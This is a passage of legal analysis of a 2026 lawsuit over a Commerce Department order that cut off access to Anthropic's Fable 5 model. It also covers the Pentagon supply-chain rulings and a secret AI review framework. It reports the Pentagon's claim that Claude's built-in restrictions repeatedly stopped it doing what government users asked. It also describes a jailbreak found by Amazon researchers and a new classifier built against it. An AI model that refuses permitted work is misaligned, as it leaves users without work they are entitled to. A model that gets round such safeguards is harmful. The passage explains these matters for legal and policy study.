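The missing identification is a better ground because the requirement is in the statute, and a sympathetic judge could read it as forbidding the Secretary to use section 4817 on technology the agencies have not identified. The government would answer that a limit on one power is not a prohibition, and that ECRA also gives Commerce a general power to require licences. Under the APA, the government could not have used the second argument, because courts judge an agency on the grounds it gave at the time. In an ultra vires case, the question is closer to whether the official had the power at all, so a judge might accept a source of authority that Lutnick never cited.

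Congress wrote the rule on informational materials as a prohibition, so its form best suits an ultra vires claim. But no court had decided whether a model's answers count as informational materials, so a judge could hardly call the violation clear. The missing identification probably gave Legion its best chance, though a small one, since a judge could resolve the issue by reading one section and asking the government for one document.

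### Constitutional claims

Courts assume that Congress has not barred constitutional claims unless it clearly says so, and ECRA's exemption does not mention them. But Legion could not have avoided the exemption just by relabelling its statutory arguments as constitutional ones. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court held that an allegation that the President exceeded his statutory authority is not, by itself, a constitutional claim. Judge Lin relied on *Dalton* when she rejected Anthropic's ultra vires challenge to President Trump's order that every federal agency stop using the company's products.

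A due process claim would have suited Anthropic better than Legion. On 18 August 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, in a dispute about the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies". According to Judge Lin, the ruling means the government must normally warn a company, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing before labelling it a security risk. The government can act first only if it shows a particular need for urgency.

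Anthropic got no such chance, if its account of 12 June is right. Commerce could have answered that a working jailbreak required urgent action, and that a licence requirement does not stigmatise a company the way a blacklist does. Even a win might not have restored the models, because a court could have sent the order back to Commerce without cancelling it, as the D.C. Circuit did with the Pentagon's designation of Hesai.

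As a customer, Legion was affected by the order less directly than Anthropic was. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's certification, because the government had acted against the home and harmed the residents only indirectly. Commerce could have made the same argument about Anthropic's customers.

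### Deference on national security

Each side can cite recent Supreme Court decisions. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court accepted a security rationale for restricting travel from several mostly Muslim countries, despite what Trump had said about Muslims. A year later, in *Department of Commerce v. New York*, it rejected a contrived reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. Tuli (2026) argues in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* that courts must separate genuine national security judgments from pretextual ones.

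Under that approach, the weight due to the June 12 letter would depend heavily on who had evaluated Fable 5. A written assessment that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation made before the letter went out would deserve considerable weight, and a decision based mainly on a call from Amazon's chief executive would deserve less. But a court could consider this difference only in a claim where the government's reasons mattered, and an ultra vires claim mostly concerns whether the government had the legal power to act.

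### The two supply-chain rulings

Two courts considered how far to defer to the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic and reached opposite results within a month. The Pentagon had acted under two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

The designation before Judge Lin rested on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a military system. She accepted that courts owe the government deference on security, but found no articulable reason to suspect Anthropic of planning sabotage. Days before announcing the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. The day after the Pentagon finalised the designation, a senior official wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. During the case, the Pentagon backed away from its original fear that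 Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude during an operation, because the company had no access to models already deployed on military systems.

Lin ruled that the designation violated the statute and was arbitrary, and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. She decided to vacate the designation and issue an injunction.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The statute in that case, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to disrupt its use, so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the exclusion. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.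 A disagreement over an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. It also found that prompt notice and a later chance to contest the exclusion satisfied due process. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The outcome was unsurprising. In April, the panel had refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao asked whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic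 Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports.

Both rulings could still be overturned. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse thought the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). When the full court agrees to rehear a case, it ordinarily cancels the panel's judgment. Axios expected the government to appeal the California ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

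### What the rulings mean for an export case

The supply-chain laws gave Anthropic a kind of review that ECRA does not allow. Lin could apply the APA. Congress sent challenges under section 4713 directly to the D.C. Circuit, which considered whether the exclusion was arbitrary as well as whether the statute allowed it. The Pentagon therefore had to defend its reasons even in the D.C. Circuit case, which Anthropic lost.

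The D.C. Circuit case also differs because the Pentagon was deciding whose products it and its contractors would use for its own work, while Lutnick was restricting what Anthropic could sell to everyone else. Lin gave the government less latitude where it went beyond its role as a customer and acted as a regulator. By that reasoning, the government would also get less latitude for the June 12 letter. But Congress has given the executive unusually wide discretion over exports.

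Proving retaliation would have been harder as well. Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic in the same posts that announced its punishment. Lutnick's short letter contained no such attacks, and Hegseth, who praised it, ran a different department. Lin distinguished an earlier case in which an appeals court found hostile remarks insufficient to prove retaliation when they appeared only in talking points issued alongside an executive order. On the public evidence, the June 12 letter looks more like that executive order than like Hegseth's order.

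Both rulings came after Legion had dropped its case. The D.C. Circuit's opinion matters more for anyone who brings a similar case in Washington, because it binds the trial judges there as long as it stands. The majority deferred to the Pentagon's concern about whether Claude would perform reliably, and judges who take that view would probably also defer to Commerce's concern about a jailbreak. That deference applies to how dangerous Fable 5 was and not to whether a prompt from Toronto is an export, but the ultra vires test would give the government almost as much latitude on the second question.

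## Whether Legion could sue and whether its harm justified emergency relief

The June 12 letter bound Anthropic, not Legion, so Legion had to show standing before a judge would consider the arguments about exports or informational materials. Standing requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court ruling would probably remedy. To get Fable 5 back within weeks, Legion also had to persuade the judge that it could not wait for a final decision.

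Legion was challenging an order that regulated another party. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court wrote that standing is ordinarily "substantially more difficult" to establish in such cases, because the plaintiff's harm depends on how the regulated party reacts.

Legion named Lutnick among the defendants, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). This mattered because the government's immunity might have blocked a suit against the United States alone.

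### Two losses with different causes

Legion could easily show an injury. It said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, and the model stopped working on 12 June. In a filing quoted by Bloomberg, Legion said each day of the directive "sidelines its engineers". Even a small injury can give a plaintiff standing, so Legion's having used Fable 5 for only three days would not have mattered for standing.

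The letter's terms covered Legion's developers in Canada, but its US staff lost access because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. Legion would therefore have lost the model even if every employee had been an American in San Jose, although TechRadar reported that it lost access because it employs developers in Canada.

The Canadians' harm is directly linked to the government. On Commerce's reading of the letter, Anthropic could not serve them without a licence it did not have. The Supreme Court accepted a looser link in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), in which ranchers and irrigation districts challenged a wildlife agency's opinion that had led another federal agency to hold back their water. The second agency was technically free to ignore the opinion, but the Court let the ranchers sue because the opinion had a "determinative or coercive effect" on the agency that controlled the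 water. Anthropic had less freedom than that agency because it faced criminal penalties.

The government had a better argument about the US staff. Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving Americans in the United States, and a plaintiff generally cannot sue the government over an injury that comes from a third party's "independent action". Legion's complaint echoes this test with the phrase "no independent action".

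*Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, attributed the total shutdown to the scope of the directive, which supports Legion. Legion doesn't have to show that the government left Anthropic no choice. In the 2019 census case, the Supreme Court let states sue over a citizenship question because some households would predictably refuse to answer the census, even though refusing is illegal. The government's responsibility is surely at least as clear when a company predictably obeys its order.

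That argument would have weakened with time. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in ninety minutes, but within a month or two it might have asked business customers to certify which employees were citizens or permanent residents. The government could then have blamed Anthropic for any American still locked out. Legion sued after eleven days, probably too soon for the government to make that case convincingly.

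Legion did not need to win this point. A plaintiff who seeks the same remedy for several injuries needs only one of them for standing, and the loss of access for Legion's Canadian developers would have been enough. A firm with only American staff would have had to rely entirely on the harder argument.

### Whether a win would have restored access

Because only Anthropic could turn Fable 5 back on, the government could also have argued that a win against Commerce would not help Legion. Poor patients lost on this ground in *Simon v. Eastern Kentucky Welfare Rights Organization* (1976), where they challenged a tax ruling that let hospitals keep their charitable status while giving less free care. The Supreme Court dismissed the suit because it was unclear whether the hospitals would treat more poor patients without the ruling.

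Anthropic's likely response was much easier to predict. It had been selling Fable 5 until the letter arrived, objected the same evening, and said it wanted the matter resolved as quickly as possible. The Supreme Court accepted a similar prediction in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), in which fuel producers challenged federal approval of California's vehicle rules. Those rules bound carmakers, and the government's side argued that carmakers might keep building electric cars anyway. The Court let the producers sue because carmakers would probably sell at least some more petrol cars without the rules. Anthropic restored the models after Commerce withdrew the letter, but courts judge standing by the facts at the time of filing.

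Temporary relief was less certain to work than a final judgment. If a judge had blocked enforcement and an appeals court had later reversed the order, Commerce might have tried to punish Anthropic for what it did while the order was in effect. In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), individual justices disagreed about whether a preliminary injunction protects people from such penalties, and the Court has never settled the question. Anthropic was negotiating with Commerce at the time and might have kept Fable 5 off until the appeal was over, or asked the department for written assurance first.

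Legion would probably have had standing despite this doubt, since a remedy only has to be likely.

### The WeChat and TikTok users

In 2020, users of TikTok and of WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, sued over Commerce Department prohibitions that applied only to the companies supplying services to the apps. The users could still lawfully send messages and post videos for as long as the apps worked.

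Users won preliminary injunctions in both disputes. In San Francisco, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler blocked the WeChat prohibitions in September, in *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump*. In Philadelphia, Judge Beetlestone ruled for the three TikTok creators in *Marland* in October. Both judges granted relief even though the prohibitions bound others and not the users themselves, so these cases support Legion's right to sue as a customer.

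Both apps in those cases were still running, so an injunction only had to keep things as they were. But Fable 5 was already off, so Legion needed Anthropic to turn it back on as well as the government to stop enforcing the order.

The users also had stronger evidence than Legion that waiting would hurt them. Beeler found that many Chinese Americans had no real substitute for WeChat, partly because China blocks most of the alternatives that relatives there might use. Her ruling rested on the First Amendment, and courts treat even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable. Legion apparently had no constitutional claim, so it had to prove that its commercial harm was irreparable.

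An earlier ruling in the TikTok creators' case fits Legion's facts better than the one they won. In September 2020, Beetlestone denied the creators an emergency order blocking the ban on new downloads. They could keep using the version already on their phones, and she regarded the loss of updates as an inconvenience. They won only against the later prohibitions, which would have shut the app down. Legion had likewise lost the newest version of a product and kept the older ones.

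### The test for an injunction, and the missing motion

A preliminary injunction is an exceptional remedy. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the plaintiff must show four things:

- it will probably win the case
- it will probably suffer irreparable harm before the case ends
- the balance of hardships favours it
- an injunction would serve the public interest

When deciding whether to grant emergency relief against the government, judges generally consider the balance of hardships and the public interest together. Legion already had difficulty showing that it was likely to win, because the Export Control Reform Act's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act left it mainly with a claim that the government had exceeded its legal authority.

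The exemption also ruled out emergency relief under section 705 of the APA, which lets a court postpone the effective date of an agency's action while reviewing it. The union federation in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Sonderling* (2026) asked for such a postponement, or alternatively a preliminary injunction, against a federal rule that it said took effect too soon. The judge heard argument on 29 June and refused on 2 July because the federation had not shown irreparable harm. Section 705 would have helped Legion because it applies to the order itself, so a judge could have suspended the licence requirement for all of Anthropic's customers. But section 705 is in the chapter that ECRA makes inapplicable, so Legion would have needed an injunction, which might have covered only Legion.

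Legion probably never formally applied for a preliminary injunction. It announced the request in its complaint, but the court's local rules require a separate application with supporting evidence attached, so the conflicting press accounts of whether Legion had asked for an injunction may all be accurate. No published account describes such an application, a hearing, or sworn evidence about Legion's finances. The rules also give the other side seven days to respond, so even if Legion had applied on the day it sued, the government's response would have been due at about the time Commerce withdrew the letter.

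### "Immediate, irreparable, and existential"

Legion used those words in its complaint to describe the harm. The last of them matters most in Washington because of *Wisconsin Gas Co. v. FERC* (1985). In that case, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend federal energy regulators' orders that gas companies said would cost them large sums. It held that a recoverable financial loss is irreparable only if it "threatens the very existence of the movant's business". The harm must also be certain, great and directly caused by the challenged order. The court required proof and gave no weight to bare allegations.

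Alexi, an AI company that serves lawyers, had failed this test in the same court six months before Legion sued. It had lost access to legal data from its supplier, Fastcase, and asked for an emergency order to get it back. According to LawNext's *Court Denies Alexi's Emergency Motion to Restore Access to Fastcase Data* (2025), Judge Leon said a company must show either that its losses are impossible to calculate or that they threaten its survival. Alexi had shown neither, so he refused the order without considering who would win the case. He left open its request for a longer-lasting injunction.

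Alexi was fighting another company, which could pay damages if it lost. The government's immunity would normally prevent Legion from recovering lost profits, so Legion could argue that the rule in *Wisconsin Gas*, which concerns recoverable losses, did not apply to it. The D.C. Circuit gave that argument some support in *In re NTE Connecticut* (2022), a dispute over a planned power plant, where it treated a company's financial harm as irreparable because the company could not be compensated later. But many trial judges in Washington still require the loss to be serious, since otherwise almost anyone suing the government could meet the test by showing a small financial loss.

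Legion could not easily show a serious loss, because it had sold its software for months before its three days with Fable 5. Its developers in Canada could still use Claude Opus 4.8 and other companies' models. The development team had presumably been doing its job without Fable 5 a week earlier, although The Next Web writes that it lost the ability to do that job when access ended.

"The pace of frontier AI advancement is blistering," Legion told the court in response, and it argued that a company cannot regain competitive ground it loses during a suspension. The argument has some force because a start-up may win or lose a law firm's business for years on one demonstration, and nobody could say afterwards which customers a better model would have brought in. Judges sometimes accept such losses as grounds for emergency relief because they are so hard to calculate.

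But Anthropic had switched off Fable 5 for Legion's competitors at the same moment. Rivals that used OpenAI's models were no better equipped than they had been on 8 June. Legion lost the lead it might have built over those rivals, along with whatever work its engineers had to redo. It would have had a stronger claim if Anthropic had found a way to restore access for Americans only, because competitors with all-American teams could then have moved ahead while Legion's Canadian developers stayed on the older model.

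To prove an existential threat, Legion would have needed evidence such as its cash reserves, cancelled contracts, or a product that worked on Fable 5 and failed on Opus 4.8. It could easily have compared the two models on its own drafting tasks. Without such evidence, a judge following *Wisconsin Gas* would probably have refused the injunction on this ground alone.

### The other users and the security interest

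If the judge had gone on to consider the public interest, Legion could have argued that the shutdown harmed a great many other people. Fable 5's customers lost access to the model, and the cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers who had Mythos 5 lost a tool for finding weaknesses before attackers did.

The interruption of the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation helps Legion more than the inconvenience to ordinary subscribers does, because it suggests that the letter harmed security as well as business. The institute's further work might have shown whether the jailbreak was as serious as officials feared, and few other organisations could have given the Commerce Department an independent answer.

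The government would have replied that the court should not risk lifting the restriction, because if a foreign army then obtained attack code from Fable 5, no later ruling could take it back. Judges take such arguments seriously. In *Winter*, the Supreme Court let the Navy continue sonar training that might injure whales because it gave great weight to officers' views about military readiness. The D.C. Circuit had done much the same in April in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

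Beeler was less deferential in the WeChat case. She accepted that the government had a significant security interest but found very little evidence that banning the app for every American user would serve it, and she said the government could have barred WeChat from official devices instead. Legion could likewise have argued that the letter was too broad because it applied the same restrictions to Canada as to North Korea. The administration's record on Anthropic's technology was also mixed. According to The Next Web, it had urged banks to adopt the technology, but it had opposed wider civilian access to Mythos while the National Security Agency kept using it. A judge could read that opposition as hypocrisy or as a sign that officials had worried about broad access well before anyone reported a jailbreak.

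The case for emergency relief would have depended heavily on how broad an injunction Legion requested. An order covering only Legion would have created little risk, since the company could have given Commerce the name of every developer who would use the model. Commerce showed that it could tell users apart when it exempted some Mythos 5 users on 26 June. But a narrow order would not have helped the British testers or the cyberdefenders, so Legion could hardly have relied on their losses to justify it. With a broad order, the court would have had to weigh those losses, but also the government's fear that it could not know who was using the model.

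## The withdrawal of the order, and whether the case survived it

Commerce lifted the licence requirement in two steps, both within a week of Legion's complaint. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted some users of Mythos 5. On 30 June, he withdrew the rest of the requirement, and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back the next day. Anthropic got this result by negotiating, and no court had ruled on whether the order was lawful.

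### The exemption of 26 June

Lutnick's second letter allowed the organisations listed in its Annex A to use Mythos 5 again, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The list included more than 100 US institutions, among them large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so Legion gained nothing.

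He credited "significant progress" in the talks, which Semafor describes as intense and daily. Axios reported that he also reserved the right to change the scope of the requirement, and to change the list "at any time".

Mythos 5, the less restricted model, came back first, probably because it had only a few known customers and Commerce could control who used it. The exemption also focused less on nationality than the June 12 letter had. An Indian engineer at a company on the exemption list could now use Mythos 5, while a British company not on the list still needed a licence. Officials did not publish the list or explain how they had chosen the organisations on it.

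### The withdrawal and its terms

On 30 June, Lutnick announced on X that he was withdrawing the controls in light of BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models (quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). He also wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The word "approve" was surprising because export law gives Commerce no general power to approve products for sale.

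Legion's lawyers described the withdrawal letter in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). In the letter, Lutnick listed three commitments from Anthropic:

- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future model releases
- to tell the government about malicious activity

Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider and to reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". He did not say what would count as a failure. Spencer Fane also points out that he promised no notice, hearing or appeal before a new order and gave Anthropic's customers no protection. The firm had just represented one of those customers, but its criticism follows from the passage it quotes.

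Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes more fully what the company had agreed to do. Anthropic would give government testers expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and assign technical staff to help the testers. It would quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks, let them test its fixes, and show them its threat reports before publication. It would also set aside computing power for government research and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

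Anthropic described the commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and federal testers had already worked on Fable 5 before its launch. The company also said it was still coordinating with the government over which other partners, American and foreign, could have Mythos 5, although it no longer needed a licence to serve any of them.

### The new safeguard

To deal with the jailbreak, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous-looking requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. In some of the remaining cases, Fable 5 may give information that is too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

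The 99% figure measures resistance to one known technique, so it does not show how well Fable 5 would withstand one that nobody had yet reported.

The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably innocent, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past them would still reach nothing dangerous. It believed Amazon's technique had got only that far. A Steptoe columnist who had already seen Fable 5 block routine patent questions involving pharmaceutical products found the filters even more sensitive after the model returned. Legion's developers used the model to write software, so for them it was slightly more restrictive than before the shutdown.

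Anthropic says researchers from Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The center's view is known only through Anthropic, the company it was assessing. If that account is accurate, it is awkward for Commerce, which had found an "unacceptable risk" while the old safeguards were in place. Commerce could answer that strong safeguards may still have one gap that needs closing.

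In Anthropic's own tests, other models could find the same vulnerabilities, as the company had said on the night of the shutdown. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of these vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. These results support the security experts who had asked Lutnick to lift the order, though Anthropic chose and ran the tests itself.

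None of the published changes concerned nationality. Axios noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to keep foreign nationals from using the models, and on 1 July the company made Fable 5 available worldwide. Lutnick had imposed the order because foreigners might get access, but lifted it after Anthropic changed how the model responded to everyone. This is good evidence that the jailbreak was the officials' main concern.

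Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would rate a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two measures.

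### How Legion's case ended

Legion dropped the suit. The best evidence is the *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (Rothrock, 2026), signed under penalty of perjury on 31 August for a different lawsuit. Rothrock said that the government withdrew the directive on 30 June, and that Legion regained its access and "thereafter voluntarily dismissed the case".

Rothrock also said that Legion filed a motion for a preliminary injunction with its complaint. His sworn account is better evidence on this point than the conflicting press reports, since he ran the company and is a litigator. No published account names the judge, gives the exact date of the dismissal or reports a ruling on the motion.

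Legion probably did not need a judge's permission to drop the case. Under the federal rules, a plaintiff can dismiss a case by filing a notice if the other side has not answered the complaint or asked for summary judgment. The government normally has 60 days to answer. A first dismissal usually leaves the plaintiff free to bring the same claims again, so Legion gave up little. It also avoided a ruling that the government could have cited against the next customer to sue.

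Nothing suggests that the lawsuit led Lutnick to withdraw the order, although the government's deadline for answering Legion's motion fell at about the same time. Anthropic and Commerce had been talking since the order took effect, and people close to the talks told Semafor on 26 June that the two sides were moving towards releasing Fable 5 as well.

### Whether the case was moot

If Legion had continued its suit, the government would almost certainly have asked the judge to dismiss it as moot. Federal courts can decide only live disputes, so a plaintiff that had standing when it sued can still have its case dismissed if a court can no longer do anything useful for it. By 1 July, the court had no licence requirement to cancel and no threatened penalty to block.

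A claim for money can keep a case from becoming moot after the harmful conduct stops. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), the Supreme Court held that even a claim for one dollar is enough. Legion could not have claimed damages from the government, so it would have needed one of two exceptions to mootness.

#### Voluntary cessation

The first exception applies when a defendant voluntarily stops the conduct being challenged. Without it, an agency could withdraw an order whenever someone sued, get the case dismissed, and then issue the order again. The defendant must therefore show that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to recur.

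The Supreme Court applied this rule to a security agency in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, learned while abroad that the government had put him on its No Fly List. He said FBI agents had offered to help get him off it if he would inform on people at his mosque in Portland, Oregon. He sued, and in 2016 the government removed him from the list. An official later declared that the government would not put him back "based on the currently available information".

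All nine justices held that this did not make the case moot. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the government faces the same "formidable" burden as a private defendant. The declaration did not rule out relisting Fikre if he did the same things again, such as attending a particular mosque. The Court let his case continue even though he had been off the list for about eight years.

Lutnick promised Legion less than the official had promised Fikre. He gave no assurance that he would not reimpose the requirement, and he expressly kept the power to do so. He also did not concede that hosted access falls outside export law. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. City of New York* (2020), the Supreme Court found a challenge to a city's gun rule moot after the city had changed the rule and the state had passed a law against such restrictions, but no new law prevented Lutnick from reimposing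 the requirement.

The government's best reply would have been that Anthropic had fixed the weakness and BIS had evaluated the models again, so Commerce had no reason to repeat the order. Any later order would concern another model or another jailbreak and would be a new dispute. Some appeals courts also apply the voluntary-cessation exception more readily when a defendant seems to have stopped in order to escape a lawsuit, and Lutnick seems to have withdrawn the order because he had got what he wanted from Anthropic.

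Whether the case survived the withdrawal depends on how broadly a judge defines the conduct that might recur. The government would probably win if that conduct is an order against Fable 5 over Amazon's jailbreak. If it is the use of a private letter to require a licence for hosted access, the government would have trouble showing that it had given up the practice. The broader definition fits Legion's case better, because Legion's main argument, that using a model over the internet is not an export, does not depend on any particular jailbreak.

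#### Capable of repetition, yet evading review

The second exception covers disputes that are always over before courts can decide them. This time the plaintiff bears the burden of showing that the challenged action is too short to litigate fully and that it can reasonably expect to face the same action again.

The order lasted eighteen days, far too short a time to complete a lawsuit. Courts in Washington generally treat orders lasting less than two years as short enough to evade review. But Lutnick had set no end date, and "is informed" letters are not inherently short-lived, since those sent to chip companies often preceded a permanent rule. This one ended quickly because Anthropic and Commerce reached a deal. Legion could have argued that letters to AI developers will usually end that way because the companies have strong reasons to settle quickly, but it had only one example.

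Legion had a better argument that a similar order might harm it again. Rothrock wrote that he worked daily with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and chose the best one for each function of Legion's product. He also wrote that all of Legion's software developers except him were in Canada. A similar order against any of those four companies could therefore harm Legion, whereas a business that used only Claude would have to show that Anthropic would probably be targeted again.

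Part of the harm Rothrock described was that he might move engineers from product work to backup systems, including models on Legion's own hardware, in case of another sudden shutdown. The Supreme Court held in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) that people cannot establish standing by spending money to guard against speculative harm. A judge would probably have applied the same reasoning to Legion's precautions unless the company first showed that another shutdown was likely.

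### How judges treated the "Anti-Weaponization Fund"

Two judges faced a similar question in 2026 after the Trump administration said it had abandoned a proposed $1.8 billion "Anti-Weaponization Fund" that opponents had challenged in court. In June, a federal judge in Washington denied a preliminary injunction against the fund. He said he "must take the government at its word" that the fund was dead, according to Law360's *DC Judge Will Take Gov't 'At Its Word' Trump's Fund Is Dead*.

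At a September hearing, a federal judge in Virginia sounded more sceptical, though her remarks were not a ruling. She seemed unlikely to dismiss a challenge to the fund because she worried that the government might revive it in another form, Law360's *Judge Questions Whether 'Lawfare' Fund Fight Is Really Moot* reports.

The two judges may have agreed about the law, because a government's assurance that it has ended a programme can be enough to defeat a preliminary injunction but too weak to end the case. A preliminary injunction requires the plaintiff to show irreparable harm, which is very hard once the government says the programme has ended. But when the government asks a court to dismiss the case for the same reason, it has to prove that it will not restart the programme.

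Legion would have been in the same position. Its motion for an injunction had almost no chance after 30 June, since its developers could use Fable 5 again. It had a reasonable chance of defeating a motion to dismiss for mootness, because Lutnick had given no assurance that the restrictions were over for good. But it would then have had to argue its case under the narrow ultra vires test, with no further harm to point to and little prospect of winning, so dropping the case was a sensible decision for a small company.

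### Whether OpenAI could be next

When Legion sued, Rothrock asked what would stop the government from doing the same to another company, such as OpenAI. Within days, the government limited the release of an OpenAI model, though by request rather than by order. On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was doing it at the government's request "instead of the open access launch we were planning on", according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August 2026 article from the Center for American Progress.

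About 20 organisations, all approved by the White House, got access to the most capable version, according to Steptoe. The list was not public, and other organisations could not apply to join it. OpenAI said it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", but described the arrangement as a short-term step towards a wider launch. The administration approved the wider launch on 8 July, after twelve days.

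As with the loss of Fable 5, a firm like Legion could not use the newest model. This was less disruptive because OpenAI had not yet sold GPT-5.6 to the public, so nobody had built a product on it. Access also did not depend on nationality, so an American company with only American staff had to wait if it was not on the list.

Commerce does not appear to have sent another AI developer a letter like the one to Anthropic, although such letters are private, so one could go unnoticed for a time. Relations with Anthropic also improved. In an interview on 2 September, Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" and explained that the company had "done what we asked" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026).

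That makes another order against Anthropic less likely for as long as it keeps doing what officials ask, but it is less reassuring for a company that refuses. S&P Global reported that Kessler made his remark to Congress about the tools at BIS's disposal when Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next frontier developer to come forward. Another letter is therefore most likely if a developer rejects a request, though the memory of the first letter makes developers less likely to do so.

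### The unpublished framework

The voluntary process comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order calls for a framework under which developers would give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Developers would also work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the models before the public does. A classified testing method determines which models qualify as "covered frontier models".

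The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). An unnamed official said the White House was not going to "broadcast" things "to everyone" just because they were unclassified.

People briefed on White House meetings disclosed some details. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court brief that draws on Axios' reporting, gives the fullest summary. The framework covers only closed-source models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but apparently does not clearly define either the capabilities or the threat. During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log access to it and restrict its own employees'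 use. Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the review.

AI companies use their newest models to write software and do research, so a month without access under that last restriction could slow their other work as well as delay a launch.

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four federal offices under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) for the text, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority the government relied on. It sued on 1 September in the same Washington court as Legion. In his declaration for this case, Rothrock argued that he could plan around strict rules but not around rules he could not read. He said he did not oppose careful review of powerful models.

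The government first produced 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Later in September the two sides reached an agreement over the documents, but the administration then refused to hand over the important ones, The Information reports in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

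On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director, writing for all four offices, said it was withholding 30 records, 60 pages in total, and could release no part of them. The index of withheld records, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), includes a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

The office withheld those seven pages under three FOIA exemptions, which protect properly classified information, information that another statute keeps secret, and privileged communications within or between agencies. The first exemption is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. The third is also doubtful if the document is a finished policy that officials have shown to companies, because that exemption mainly protects internal advice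 and drafts. The government may have better grounds for withholding some passages than all seven pages.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The relevant section of the President's executive order says that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. According to HSF Kramer, the administration has repeatedly stressed that the framework is voluntary and is meant to balance American leadership in AI with concern about cybersecurity.

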